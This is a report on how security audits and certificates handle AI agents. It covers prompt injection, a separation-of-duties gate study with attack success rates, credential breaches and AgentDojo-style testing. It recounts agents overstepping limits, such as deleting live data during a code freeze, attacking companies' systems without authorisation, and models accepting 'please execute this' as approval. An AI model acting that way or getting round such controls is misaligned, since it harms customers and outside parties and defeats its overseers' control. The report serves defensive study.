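A company can write rules that account for more of the circumstances. If a code freeze is a setting that the database checks, the database can refuse every deletion until a named person lifts the freeze. An application can keep deleted records for thirty days, so that a bad deletion takes an afternoon to undo instead of destroying a business. Both measures depend on someone having foreseen the kind of mistake and found something a computer can check, because a computer can't enforce a general rule against whatever the customer would later regret.

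Annex A does not require a company to judge whether a permitted action makes sense at the moment an agent takes it. Clause 6.1.3 could require the company to add such a control, but only once it had identified the risk, and an access review that finds every permission justified will not reveal that risk. The closest control in Annex A is 5.3, which requires a company to separate conflicting duties. In accounting, for example, the clerk who requests a payment should not also approve it.

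### Separating the agent from the approval

*Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (Jing, 2026) applies this principle to agents that can run commands and change files. A planner proposes an action, and a policy gate approves or rejects it by fixed rules, without using a language model. An executor carries out only approved actions, and an auditor reviews the log on a schedule. Each approval works once, and only for the exact file that the gate examined.

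The test had 313 cases, including 54 ordinary tasks, 74 openly dangerous operations and 122 attempts to disguise a dangerous operation. Jing assumed that the agent itself was hostile or that an attacker had taken it over. When the agent's commands ran directly, 98.3% of attacks succeeded, compared with 7.7% under the full design. Much of the improvement came from the operating system's sandbox, which limits what a program can reach. With everything except the sandbox in place, 30.8% of attacks succeeded.

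However, the system refused 11.1% of legitimate tasks. The figure was 20.4% before Jing reviewed the refusals case by case and corrected it. A programmer whose agent refuses one in nine legitimate tasks will probably press for looser rules, so an auditor should check how the rules have changed since the company installed them.

Jing also tried the easier approach of telling the model to seek approval before doing anything dangerous. Three models from different families, given this instruction, together permitted 78.1% of the dangerous operations and 94.7% of the disguised ones. One model treated the words "please execute this" as approval and permitted every dangerous operation. Jing concludes that "a prompt is a request, not an enforcement mechanism", and this description also fits Lemkin's eleven warnings fairly well. Anthropic's reruns of Opus 4.7 suggest that a clear instruction can still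 change how often a model does harm, so it is worth giving one as long as nothing important depends on it alone.

The models were also inconsistent. When Jing gave the same model the same case five times, with settings meant to minimise variation, the answers agreed in only 48.7–71.3% of cases. An auditor who saw an agent ask for approval once would therefore know little about what it would do the next time, whereas the policy gate always returns the same decision for the same action.

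Two of Jing's side results matter for any audit that relies on documents. The tests exposed four faults that Jing had not found by reviewing the design. One let the agent swap a file after the gate had approved it, and another let it reuse an approval. Both versions had an approval step on paper, and an auditor who read the design would probably have accepted either.

The log itself lost records, without an error message, when several processes wrote to it at once. It lost 9.66% of them with two processes and 31.32% with eight. An auditor checking a day's log under control 8.15 would see entries that all looked complete. To discover the loss, she would have to compare the log with a separate count of the agent's actions.

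These figures come from one researcher, Jing, who built both the system and the test. Jing fixed the cases before trying any version, which guards against tailoring the test to the results, but it also means no attacker adapted to the final design. The test left out supply-chain attacks and agents that work together to get around the rules. The second omission matters because companies increasingly use one agent to check another, much as they bar a clerk from approving her own payment. Two agents running on the same model may make the same mistake, or one may simply pass the other's request along.

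Separation of duties would have helped more in some of the three incidents than in others. A gate with a rule against deleting live data during a freeze would have stopped Replit's agent. Amazon needed the separation in its release process, where adding code and approving it for release should have required two different credentials. In Anthropic's tests, a gate would have needed a list of the systems the models were allowed to attack, and nobody had written one.

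### Whose harm counts

ISO/IEC 27001 concerns risks to the information a company holds, and the three incidents fit that description to different degrees.

| Incident | Who suffered or could have suffered | How the harm would enter an ISO/IEC 27001 risk assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Replit | A customer whose database Replit stored | Directly, as a loss of information that the company held for someone else |
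| Amazon Q | Programmers with files on their own computers | Mostly through the cost to Amazon, such as claims and lost customers |
| Claude | Companies with no connection to Anthropic, and those companies' users | Only through the cost to Anthropic |

The strangers in the last row had the least protection. They had no contract with Anthropic, had never seen its certificates and could not have asked for its Statement of Applicability. An assessor who considered only harm to Anthropic might count lawsuits and damage to its reputation, which may be large enough to justify good safeguards. But the company would then protect strangers in proportion to the trouble they could cause it, which would give it no reason to protect a small firm that never discovers an intrusion.

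The impact assessment in ISO/IEC 42001 is better suited to such harm, because it counts the harm regardless of its effect on the company. It is less clear that anyone would have thought to assess a test, since clause 6.1.4 focuses on deployment and use, and a security test of an unreleased model is not a deployment in the ordinary sense. An assessor could reasonably have examined only the product that customers would use.

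The three companies also differ in whether they hold an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate for the agent concerned. Anthropic has one for its commercial products. AWS has one too, but the AI services it names are Amazon Bedrock, Amazon Q Business, Amazon Textract and Amazon Transcribe. Amazon Q Business, which answers questions from a company's documents, is a different product from Amazon Q Developer, so a buyer who saw "Amazon Q" and "ISO/IEC 42001" on the same page could wrongly conclude that the certificate names Amazon Q Developer. Replit describes its division of responsibilities as based on ISO/IEC 42001, which a company can do without a certifier's agreement.

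A thorough impact assessment does not ensure that the people harmed find out. When Anthropic first contacted the three organisations in July 2026, it reached two of them, and neither had noticed the intrusion. ISO/IEC 42001 has a control on telling users about incidents, but these organisations were not users. Another control requires a way for outsiders to report harm, which helps only those who know about it. Anthropic has since notified everyone affected, which it could do because it had kept the transcripts and gone back to read them.

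## Salesloft Drift and LiteLLM: failures that audited controls do address

Existing kinds of security control address some breaches of AI products. In August 2025 an intruder used access tokens stolen from Drift, an AI chat product, to copy other companies' customer records. In March 2026 an attacker published malicious versions of LiteLLM, a software package that some agents use to connect to models. Both attackers used stolen credentials and did not have to fool a model. Several controls in Annex A of ISO/IEC 27001 are meant to protect credentials.

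### Stolen tokens at Drift

Companies put Drift's chatbot on their websites to talk to visitors. Salesloft, which sells software to sales teams, acquired Drift in 2024, according to The Record. Drift connects to its customers' other systems, such as Salesforce, where many companies keep their customer records. For each connection it holds an OAuth token, a digital key that lets one program use another on a customer's behalf without the customer's password. Anyone who copies the token can use it too.

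*Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), Google's report on the thefts, describes what the intruder did with the tokens. Salesloft explained the earlier steps in September, after an investigation by Google's security firm Mandiant. SecurityWeek quotes Salesloft's statement that the intruder first entered the company's GitHub account in March. The table combines the two descriptions and adds the closest controls in Annex A.

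| Date in 2025 | What happened | Closest controls |
|---|---|---|
| March–June | The intruder copied material from Salesloft's GitHub repositories, added a guest user and set up automated workflows | 5.16 and 5.18, identities and access rights; 8.4, source code |
| Later | The intruder entered Drift's AWS environment and took customers' tokens | 5.17, authentication information; 8.2, privileged access |
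| 8–18 August | The intruder exported data from customers' Salesforce accounts | 8.15 and 8.16, logging and monitoring |
| 20 August | Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's Salesforce tokens | 5.26, response to incidents |
| 28 August | Google advised customers to treat every token stored in Drift as compromised | 5.19–5.22, suppliers |

An ordinary access review could have caught the guest user, because the reviewer would list everyone with access to the repositories and ask who had invited each person. An auditor could do the same in a few minutes. But a review that started from the staff list would have missed the guest, who was not an employee.

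Google told The Hacker News (2025) in August that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations. In September, The Hacker News (2025) reported that 22 had confirmed an impact. The larger figure may include companies that lost nothing, and the smaller one depends on which companies investigated and were willing to say so.

Larsen and colleagues judge that the intruder mainly wanted more credentials. The intruder counted the records in each Salesforce account, exported them, and searched them for passwords, AWS keys and tokens for Snowflake, a data storage service. The exports included support cases, where people sometimes paste passwords when asking for help. A customer might therefore have had to replace credentials it had never given Drift.

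The logs were more useful here than in the attack on Copilot. The intruder deleted the query jobs but left the logs intact, so customers could investigate what had been taken. The suspicious activity was also easier to recognize. Many of the IP addresses Google linked to the campaign belonged to Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from, and one of the programs used the name "Salesforce-Multi-Org-Fetcher". A customer that knew Drift's normal traffic could have noticed the difference.

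A customer could also have restricted the token to Drift's own IP addresses, where the service allowed it. An auditor can test this restriction by trying the token from a different address.

Customers' records of their suppliers also mattered. Salesloft at first indicated that customers without the Salesforce connection were unaffected. Two days after Google published its report, however, it found that the intruder had also used tokens for Drift's email connection to access a very small number of Google Workspace mail accounts. A customer with a list of every system it had connected to Drift could have revoked the remaining tokens that afternoon, without first having to find them.

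### LiteLLM and the compromised scanner

LiteLLM gives developers a single interface to more than 100 models. The security company Snyk put LiteLLM's downloads at about 3.4 million a day, according to heise online's *Supply chain attack on LiteLLM* (2026). On 24 March 2026 an attacker uploaded two malicious versions of LiteLLM to PyPI, the public repository from which programmers install Python packages. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), these versions searched a computer for secrets, including cloud credentials and database passwords, and sent them to a web address that resembled one of LiteLLM's own.

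PyPI blocked the two versions after about 40 minutes. TechInformed reports that a bug in the malware caused the crash that exposed it, so the quick response was partly luck.

Some of the people at risk had never chosen LiteLLM. According to LiteLLM's notice, agent frameworks and MCP servers may install it automatically as a dependency. If the mail assistant used such a framework, the software company could have run the malicious version without listing LiteLLM as a supplier. Control 5.21 covers the supply chain behind a supplier, but to apply it here the company would need a list of every package its product installs.

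The attacker got in through Trivy, a security scanner. LiteLLM's build pipeline, the automated steps that test its code and publish new versions, ran Trivy to look for known flaws. Trivy's maintainer, Aqua Security, says someone used stolen credentials to publish malicious versions of the scanner on 19 March. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2* (2026), the public advisory on the LiteLLM releases, traces them to a token exposed through Trivy. Most companies meet control 8.8 by scanning, so LiteLLM was doing something an auditor would normally want to see.

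Dholakia and Jaff (2026), who run LiteLLM, name three causes of the breach in *Security Townhall Updates*. Their account is unusually specific for a company that has just had a breach. The controls and checks in the table do not come from their account.

| Cause | Closest controls | LiteLLM's remedy | What an auditor could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| All build steps shared one environment | 8.3, access restriction; 8.31, separate environments | Separate environments for unit tests, integration tests, scans and publishing | Whether the scanner can read the publishing credentials |
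| Long-lived publishing credentials sat in that environment | 5.17, authentication information; 8.2, privileged access | Credentials that expire soon after use | When the current credential expires |
| The pipeline did not specify which version of Trivy to run | 5.21, supply chain; 8.9, configuration | Fixed versions, and a waiting period before upgrades | Whether the settings name an exact version |

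An auditor can answer all three questions from the pipeline's settings, and the answers hold for every release until someone changes those settings. But none of these controls mentions build pipelines or fixed versions, so the auditor would have to know to ask about them.

The usual sample of code changes would have missed the problem. Dholakia and Jaff found no malicious code in LiteLLM's main source code, apparently because the attacker uploaded the packages directly to PyPI. In the Amazon Q incident, by contrast, the hostile text entered the public repository. An auditor could have sampled eight changes to LiteLLM's code and found a proper approval for each while the scanner had access to the publishing credentials.

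Specifying exact versions also protected users of LiteLLM's official Docker image, a ready-made package of the software and its components. LiteLLM's waiting period is a reasonable compromise between fixed versions and prompt updates. A company that waits a week before most upgrades can still meet a 30-day deadline for patches, provided it makes an exception for urgent ones.

### When a control fails

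A breach that falls under an existing control, such as a rule that only the publishing step may read the publishing credentials, can mean that the company never had the control, that it had one only on paper, or that the audit evidence was unsound.

If the company has no such rule and has never restricted the credentials, the control is missing. A competent auditor who asks about the credentials will discover this, and the company can fix the settings. If the policy contains the rule but the scanner can still read the credentials, the control exists only on paper, and the auditor has to look at the settings because reading the policy won't reveal the problem. If the file records a check of the settings that nobody made, the evidence is unsound, and a buyer cannot tell a good company from a bad one, however well ISO wrote the control.

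Dholakia and Jaff's account shows that the restriction was not working, but it does not show whether LiteLLM's policies required it. Even less is public about Salesloft. CyberScoop noted in September 2025 that the company had not explained how the intruder got into its GitHub account. Salesloft might have had no rule on guest users, or a good rule that nobody followed.

The evidence behind LiteLLM's certifications may also have been unsound. Its website advertised a SOC 2 Type 2 report and an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate. TechInformed, citing a TechCrunch report of 26 March, writes that a company called Delve had handled the earlier certification work.

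### The accusations against Delve

Delve sells software that is supposed to automate compliance. It supplies policies, collects evidence and connects customers with auditors. A few days before the attack on LiteLLM, an anonymous customer accused it of faking much of this. DeepDelver (2026), in *Delve*, alleges that the company gave customers made-up board meeting minutes and wrote the auditors' conclusions itself, and that audit firms then signed those conclusions without checking them.

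The accusation rests partly on a leaked spreadsheet with links to draft reports. DeepDelver says the drafts already contained the auditor's tests and conclusions when customers were asked to fill in their details. In one test entry, someone had typed "g" as the company's name, and the letter appeared in the finished draft, including under the heading for the independent auditor's report. According to Corporate Compliance Insights, the investigation counted 493 nearly identical SOC 2 reports out of 494.

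Delve denies the accusations. On 20 March it replied that it does not conduct audits, that only independent licensed auditors issue the final reports, and that customers may bring their own auditor. According to Inc., it attributed the similarities to standard industry templates. Four days later it offered customers free repeat audits and penetration tests. The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026) quotes a 3 April video in which the founders called the posts "a coordinated smear campaign" built on fabricated claims and screenshots taken out of context.

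Templates could reasonably explain similar descriptions of, say, how a cloud provider protects its buildings, but they are a poor explanation for conclusions written before anyone had examined the company. The dispute therefore depends largely on whether the leaked drafts are what DeepDelver says they are, and whether the auditors did work that the drafts do not show. The case about ISO/IEC 27001 is weaker. DeepDelver concentrates on SOC 2, and for the ISO certificates relies mostly on registration forms found in the leak and on business links between the audit firms.

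The Tech reported that by April the start-up investor Y Combinator had removed Delve from its directory, which one of the founders described as "parting ways". Several customers had also announced that they were moving to competitors. Neither fact shows whether the accusations are true, since an investor or customer may leave just to avoid the publicity.

Meanwhile, Dholakia had announced in *LiteLLM + Vanta* that LiteLLM would recertify for both SOC 2 Type 2 and ISO/IEC 27001 with Vanta, a competitor of Delve, and would look for independent auditors. LiteLLM's *Our Updated SOC 2 Type 2 Report Is Available* later reported that the recertification was complete. It doesn't mention ISO/IEC 27001, so a buyer who needs that certificate should ask for it separately.

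The accusations give buyers a reason to put less weight on the earlier certificates, but they don't show that LiteLLM's own evidence was false or that a better audit would have prevented the attack. An honest auditor with two days and a list of code changes might never have opened the scanner's settings.

### What unsound evidence would do to the case for ISO/IEC 27001

The defence of ISO/IEC 27001 based on clause 6.1 assumes that a company looks for its own risks. DeepDelver alleges that Delve's customers could complete the risk assessment by accepting the same ten ready-made risks. If so, a company selling a mail assistant would have assessed the same risks as one selling payroll software, and planted emails might not be among them. The clause would then add nothing to Annex A, because nobody would have looked at the product.

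A template can be a reasonable start, since a small company that has never assessed a risk will probably do better with ten examples than with a blank page. The auditor can find out whether the company went beyond the template by asking which risks it added and why it rated one of them as it did.

DeepDelver also describes a public "trust page" that listed security measures before the customer had done any work. After the process ended, the page still claimed a penetration test and a trial data recovery, though by this account the company had done neither. Buyers often see such a page before a report, and some will never ask for the report.

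The low price was some warning. DeepDelver writes that Delve first asked $15,000 for SOC 2 and came down to $6,000, with ISO/IEC 27001 and a 200-hour penetration test included. Even if all of that money went to the penetration test, the testers would get at most $30 an hour. A low price isn't proof of anything on its own, but a buyer may reasonably ask how many days the auditors spent and what they looked at.

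In *Delve into compliance theatre*, McKenzie attributes the demand for cheap audits to the way these frameworks spread. Large buyers require them of their suppliers, which brings in many small companies that want the document more than the security. The rising number of SOC 2 engagements has also prompted guidance for accountants who review other firms' work, described in Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks*.

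A sceptical buyer can check whether any of the tests listed in a SOC 2 Type 2 report concern the product she is buying. DeepDelver found one report that claimed to cover five areas, from security to privacy, but listed tests only for security. An attentive reader could have spotted that without the leak. With an ISO certificate, she can check that the certifier is accredited and ask for the audit report, though the company may refuse to share it.

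IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) warns that if certificates turn out to be flawed, the companies that relied on them may be liable.

### Whether certified companies have fewer breaches

Two breaches cannot show whether certification works, because even if it halved the number of breaches, some certified companies would still have them. Testing whether it works would require comparing breach rates across many companies, and *LAAF* pointed out that there is little evidence yet on ISO/IEC 42001.

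A simple comparison of certified and uncertified companies would be hard to interpret, including for ISO/IEC 27001. Companies usually seek a certificate because large customers demand one. These companies tend to hold more valuable data, which attracts attackers, but they can also afford a security team. Whatever the certificate itself did, the extra attacks would make it look useless and the security team would make it look effective.

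A better study would follow the same companies before and after certification, alongside similar companies that certified later. This would control for differences that stay constant, such as industry, but not for changes that happen at the same time as certification. For example, a company might hire its first head of security, who both fixes the worst problems and applies for the certificate.

Breaches are also hard to count. For Drift, a researcher could count the 22 companies that confirmed an impact or the more than 700 that Google considered potentially affected. If certified companies keep better logs, they will discover and report more of their breaches, and may appear less secure than companies that never noticed theirs. The researcher would also have to decide which company's breach it was. The intruder got in through Salesloft, but the stolen records belonged to its customers,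 whose own certificates may have been sound.

Unsound audits would blur the comparison further. If some certified companies had never had a real audit, their breaches would count against certification, and the measured benefit would probably be smaller than that of a real audit. But the smaller figure might be the relevant one for a buyer, who often can't tell whether a certificate is backed by a real audit.

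To study agents, the researcher would need to know which companies run them, what the agents can do, and whether the certificate's scope includes them. She would also have to separate breaches that used stolen credentials from those that used planted instructions. Certified companies might well have fewer thefts like the one at Drift but just as many attacks like EchoLeak, and a single breach rate would hide that difference.

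## Certificates and standards written for AI systems and agents

Several newer schemes address prompt injection, which neither ISO standard's list of controls mentions. HITRUST, an American organisation that writes security requirements and certifies companies against them, offers a certificate for AI systems. AIUC-1 is a certificate only for agents. The Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit, publishes a matrix of AI controls and runs an assurance programme called STAR for AI. For a buyer worried about planted emails, the most important difference between these schemes is whether they require anyone to test the product by attacking it, and who does the testing.

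### HITRUST: checking the company's own tests

HITRUST certifies AI systems that a provider has put into operation. A vendor whose product sends customer reviews to an OpenAI model can apply, even if the vendor has never trained a model. A job board whose staff paste résumés into a chatbot cannot apply, because it only uses another company's system. The software company from the earlier sections could therefore have its mail assistant certified, but the businesses that buy the assistant could not.

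The AI certificate is an add-on to one of HITRUST's general security certificates. The smallest of these has 44 requirements and the next has 182. HITRUST adds up to 44 more for AI, and the mail assistant would have to meet all 44 because it uses a generative model and puts confidential mail into the model's context. If the company fails the general assessment, it does not get the AI certificate either. The Drift and LiteLLM breaches support this rule because they relied on stolen credentials.

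One requirement is that the company identify "relevant AI-specific security threats (e.g., evasion, poisoning, prompt injection)" before it deploys a new model, at least every six months, and after any security incident involving the system. It has to keep a register that describes each threat and names the affected part of the system. The assessor checks a sample of entries and the dates of the reviews.

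The requirement fixes a weakness in clause 6.1 of ISO/IEC 27001, which helps only if the company thinks of the risk. The company could still misunderstand the threat. HITRUST's list of 13 threats describes prompt injection as malicious prompts from a user, which fits someone typing into a chat window better than a newsletter with a hidden instruction. The list also includes excessive agency and sensitive information in outputs. It has entries for data poisoning and model poisoning, but no separate entry for poisoning an agent's memory.

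The company must also carry out security assessments, such as penetration tests or AI red teaming (the equivalent for AI systems), at least once a year and before it deploys new models or significantly changes the supporting infrastructure. It must then act on the results. HITRUST suggests that the assessor check a sample of the reports to confirm that the company did the tests on time and dealt with the findings, but the assessor does not have to attack the system.

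The requirement's examples of threats are poisoning and model inversion, which means working out a model's training data from its answers. A red team that tested for both but never sent a planted email might therefore satisfy an assessor. Giving the assistant a new tool would not trigger another assessment, although HITRUST separately requires companies to control changes to a model's tools.

A company passes on its average score. According to HITRUST's FAQ (2024), the AI requirements must average at least 83 when the company adds them to one of the two smaller certificates. The threshold is 62 for the largest certificate, for which assessors also score written policies and procedures. If the threshold of 83 were the only condition, a company that scored 100 on 37 of the 44 requirements and zero on the other seven would pass with an average of 84. A buyer who saw only the certificate would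 not know whether input filtering was one of the seven.

HITRUST adds a check that ISO certificates lack. It reviews a sample of the AI requirements itself, in addition to the outside assessor's work, before issuing the certificate. The certificate lasts one year with the smaller assessments, or two years with the largest if the company passes an interim assessment after the first year.

HITRUST lets companies inherit all or part of the results for 25 of the 44 requirements from a certified provider, such as the model's host. They cannot inherit results for the requirements to identify threats, model them and test against them. That seems right, since the host has never seen the mail assistant's tools and cannot know what a planted email could make the assistant do.

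### AIUC-1: attacks as part of the certificate

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), the start-up behind AIUC-1, emerged in July 2025 with $15 million in funding (Fortune, 2025). According to AIUC's *Response to Consultation*, a July 2026 submission to the Financial Stability Board, outside auditors accredited by AIUC examine the controls of the company seeking certification. AIUC runs the technical tests, reviews all the material and issues the certificate. BSI, which audited Microsoft 365 while EchoLeak was unfixed, now also audits for AIUC-1, according to BSI's *AIUC Agentic AI Certification*.

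An AIUC-1 certificate applies to a specific agent and lasts 12 months, with technical tests at least every three months, as Fin's *AIUC-1 Certification* explains. ElevenLabs, which holds the certificate, describes thousands of simulated attacks modelled on real incidents in *What is AIUC-1*. The results include pass and failure rates for each risk category.

Requirement B001 calls for a testing programme to "validate system resilience against adversarial inputs and prompt injection attempts". Its controls include comprehensive tests at least every quarter, secure records of the test cases and outcomes, and a named owner and deadline for each fix. The software company's report of fifty blocked emails might satisfy an ISO auditor under control 8.29, but under B001 it would be out of date after three months. A B001 auditor would probably also expect the tests to include attempts to trigger harmful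 tool calls.

Other parts of AIUC-1 correspond closely to the incidents in earlier sections. Requirement C006 covers security flaws in outputs, and its examples of safeguards include blocking unsafe web addresses and displaying answers securely. A company following those examples would check whether its answer window loads outside images, the route that EchoLeak used. Requirement D003 restricts tool calls, and AIUC suggests rate or transaction limits as evidence of compliance. Such a limit could have kept the mail assistant from writing to the whole address book. Requirement D004 adds outside testing of tool calls every three months.

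Human approval of sensitive actions is optional. None of the numbered requirements mentions memory, although in the same submission AIUC advises financial firms to guard against manipulation through memory. Its testers may well try such attacks, but a buyer would have to ask whether they do.

The requirements also do not specify how many attacks may succeed. If one planted email in 200 works against the mail assistant and one in 20 works against a competitor's, both products might be certified, depending on how AIUC judges the results. A buyer would learn more from those rates than from the certificate.

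Scope is a problem here, as it is with ISO. Lenny Zeltser, a security executive, points out in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that the standard does not define "AI agent", so the vendor decides which agent to certify and with which tools and data. The software company could submit a version of its assistant that only reads mail, then sell one that also sends it. Zeltser advises buyers to find out which tools, model versions and data flows the audit covered. He also warns that vendors can meet some of the requirements on safety and harm to society with documents alone.

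| | HITRUST | AIUC-1 |
|---|---|---|
| What it certifies | An AI system that a provider has deployed | An identified agent |
| Who examines the controls | An outside assessor, with HITRUST reviewing a sample | An auditor accredited by AIUC |
| Who attacks the product | The company, or testers it hires | AIUC |
| How often | At least yearly, and before new models | At least every three months |
| What counts as a pass | An average control score of 83 or 62 | AIUC's decision; the requirements set no attack success rate |

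### The AI Controls Matrix and STAR for AI

The Cloud Security Alliance's AI Controls Matrix is a catalogue of controls, so it is closer to Annex A than to a certificate. Version 1.0 had 243 controls in 18 domains. Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security AI Controls Matrix Turns AI Governance Into Assessment Framework* (2026) reports that version 1.1 has 247, and describes the accompanying assessment and audit materials as no less important than the added controls. In *AI Controls Matrix v1.1*, Bregkou (2026) presents the release on the Alliance's behalf as a significant update.

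The Cloud Security Alliance writes separate guidance for different kinds of company, which is useful because a software company and the host of its model are responsible for different safeguards. Its *Implementation Guidelines for Application Providers (AP)* recommends assessments at least once a year and after significant changes, by assessors whose qualifications and independence the company has verified. Assessing agents after each significant change is better than assessing them only once a year, if the company counts a new tool or model as significant.

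The guidance for auditors is less demanding in places. On a model provider's legal compliance, for example, the Cloud Security Alliance's *Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* tells auditors to "assess if technical safeguards and policy enforcement mechanisms are in place". An auditor who took the same approach to planted emails would confirm that the mail filter was switched on, much as an ISO auditor would. The guidelines also suggest reviewing SOC 2 or ISO/IEC 42001 reports where they apply, so some of the evidence may come from the older schemes.

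Companies use the STAR for AI programme to show customers how well they meet the matrix. Like the Alliance's older STAR programme for cloud services, it has a self-assessment level, so a buyer who finds a vendor in the registry should check whether anyone outside the company has examined its answers.

The Cloud Security Alliance has acknowledged that the matrix needed more on agents that escape control. In April 2026 it announced a Catastrophic Risk Annex, which it says extends the matrix and STAR for AI to the loss of human oversight, uncontrolled behaviour and large-scale irreversible harm, and concentrates on what companies can test in production. The Claude models that broke into real companies during security tests are a mild example of uncontrolled behaviour. The Alliance is introducing the annex in four phases from June 2026 to December 2027, so a STAR for AI entry may not cover these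 scenarios until then.

### Guidance, drafts and standards that an auditor can use

Official standards bodies have also been writing about attacks on AI, but most of their documents do not lead to a certificate.

| Document | Status | What a company can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 27090, on threats to AI systems | Published in October 2026 | Follow it as guidance |
| prEN 18282, on the cybersecurity of AI systems | European draft, written to support the AI Act | Prepare for the final version |
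| ETSI EN 304 223, on securing AI systems | Published European standard | Meet its mandatory requirements, which somebody could audit |
| NIST's control overlays for AI systems | Project announced in August 2025 | Use them to choose and adapt controls |

An overlay is a selection of security controls from NIST's catalogue, adapted to one kind of system. NIST plans separate overlays for single agents and for groups of agents working together. These overlays could save a company much of the work of deciding what "least privilege" means for an assistant that reads email. However, NIST does not certify companies, so a vendor's claim to be "NIST compliant" is based on its own judgement or that of an assessor it hired.

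ETSI EN 304 223 is easy to confuse with prEN 18282, because both are European and concern AI security. HackerOne's *Europe’s New AI Security Standard* explains that the ETSI document closely follows a voluntary British code of practice from January 2025 and covers AI systems from design to retirement. It contains requirements worded with "shall", which an auditor can check more easily than recommendations.

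### When a standard counts under the AI Act

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be secure. An ordinary mail assistant would probably not be high-risk, but a product that ranks job applicants would be. The article names several kinds of attack, including training data poisoning and inputs designed to make a model err, but not prompt injection. However, it also requires systems to withstand attempts by outsiders to change their use or output by exploiting their weaknesses, which covers planting malicious instructions in an email.

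The law does not specify how much resistance is enough. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal problems and shortcomings in these provisions, partly to inform the standards that will fill in the details.

A harmonised standard gives companies a safer way to show that they comply. The European Commission asks the European standards organisations to write the standard and, once they have adopted it, can publish a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. Authorities then presume that a high-risk system which conforms to the standard meets the legal requirements the standard covers. They can still challenge this "presumption of conformity", but they need evidence against it.

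Following a draft such as prEN 18282 does not give a company a presumption of conformity with the AI Act. If the final version covered only part of Article 15, the presumption would also cover only that part. For cybersecurity, a company can also gain the presumption through a certificate from an official EU cybersecurity scheme that the Commission has listed in the EU's Official Journal for this purpose. HITRUST, AIUC-1 and STAR for AI are private schemes and do not qualify. HITRUST describes its certificate as a complement to the Act and "not a complete compliance assessment" for it.

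An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate gives no presumption of conformity either. The standard became a European standard when CEN approved it in March 2026, but the presumption depends on the Commission publishing a reference to it under the AI Act. A more basic problem is that the certificate covers a management system, while the Act requires the high-risk system itself to be secure.

### Whether the new certificates are worth their cost

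The case for the new schemes is strongest where the ISO standards are vague. A Resilient Cyber contributor who belongs to the AIUC-1 consortium argues that companies without a suitable standard "are left to improvise, usually poorly". Shared tests can also save work, because one competent tester could serve every customer. If 400 customers each wanted to attack the mail assistant before buying it, the software company would have to support 400 tests, and most customers would lack the skill to run a good one.

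A company selling an agent might now need ISO/IEC 27001, ISO/IEC 42001, SOC 2, HITRUST and AIUC-1 to satisfy different buyers. Much of the work overlaps, since nearly all of these schemes involve checking access rights, logs and suppliers. HITRUST sells its AI report separately from the general report that a company needs first. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, an AIUC-1 audit usually takes four to eight weeks, not counting the quarterly tests. A small vendor might do more for security by paying an engineer to remove its assistant's permission to load outside images than by paying for certification.

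The schemes' owners also have a commercial interest in them. AIUC writes the standard, accredits the auditors, tests the product, issues the certificate and makes money from the insurance that goes with it. Zeltser cites an argument by Zack Korman, another critic, that this creates a conflict of interest at every step. He compares the arrangement to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when companies paid the agencies that rated them.

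According to the Cloud Security Alliance, AIUC also helps its clients fix gaps and develop missing policies and safeguards, and then tests the result. ISO's rules bar ISO/IEC 42001 certifiers from giving such help, because they would later be assessing their own advice. AIUC's testers might, for example, be reluctant to report that a filter their colleagues had suggested was easy to bypass.

AIUC's founders reply that insurance has the opposite effect, because an insurer loses money when a certified agent causes harm. One of them, Rune Kvist, told Fortune that insurance "creates financial incentives to reduce the risk". LawAI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* makes a related argument about developers of the most advanced models. It opposes letting them choose their own safety auditors and proposes mandatory liability insurance, so that insurers risk their own money on their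 assessments.

The argument is strongest if the party that assesses the agent also pays for its failures. Mindgard's *AIUC-1 Explained* (2026) reports that AIUC earns a commission on policies from a partner insurer. If so, the partner pays the claims, while AIUC risks its commission and reputation. The partner still has reason to monitor the tests' quality, but AIUC's own incentive is weaker than its founders suggest.

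Other schemes have similar conflicts. HITRUST also writes its requirements, approves the assessors and issues the certificates, and companies pay for their own ISO audits and SOC 2 reports too. ISO certification differs in that a separate accreditation body supervises the certifier. AIUC discloses its commercial interest and writes that certificates should "inform, and never substitute for" a financial institution's own judgement. It also warns that if many institutions rely on a few testers or methods, they may all be wrong in the same way.

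Rules about agents can go out of date within months. HITRUST based the first version of its AI certificate partly on OWASP's 2023 list for LLM applications, which OWASP has since replaced twice. HITRUST now reviews new threats every quarter. Its *AI Security Threats Aren't Waiting for Security Frameworks to Catch Up* reports that in early 2026 the certificate covered over 97% of the attack techniques against AI that HITRUST's analysts had observed. This figure, like dig8ital's 80%, measures whether relevant requirements exist, not how many attacks a certified product would stop.

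AIUC also revises its standard every quarter, and by July 2026 it had merged two requirements into others and retired their numbers. Frequent revision keeps the tests relevant but makes certificates harder to compare. Two vendors certified six months apart may have met different requirements, so a buyer should ask which release each vendor was certified against.

She should also ask for the latest quarterly test results, as Zeltser recommends, because the certificate reflects only the annual audit. If the software company had given its assistant a calendar tool in May, a January certificate would not cover planted calendar invitations, but the July results might if the testers knew about the tool and tried to attack it.

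## What passing a security test shows about an agent

Requiring an attack test, as AIUC-1 does, is an obvious way to strengthen a certificate. The auditor would no longer have to judge a mail filter from its settings, because a tester would have tried to get past it. One leaked message proves that a leak is possible, but a test in which every attack fails is much harder for a buyer to interpret.

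### AgentDojo and the usual test design

Many tests of indirect prompt injection use or resemble *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024). *AgentDojo* simulates four settings: an office with email, calendar and files, a Slack workspace, a bank and a travel agency. Each test case pairs an ordinary request, such as summarising the day's appointments, with an attacker's goal, such as sending a security code to an outside address. The attacker's text sits where an outsider could plausibly put it, such as the body of an email. Pairing 97 requests with the attackers' goals in the same setting gives 629 cases.

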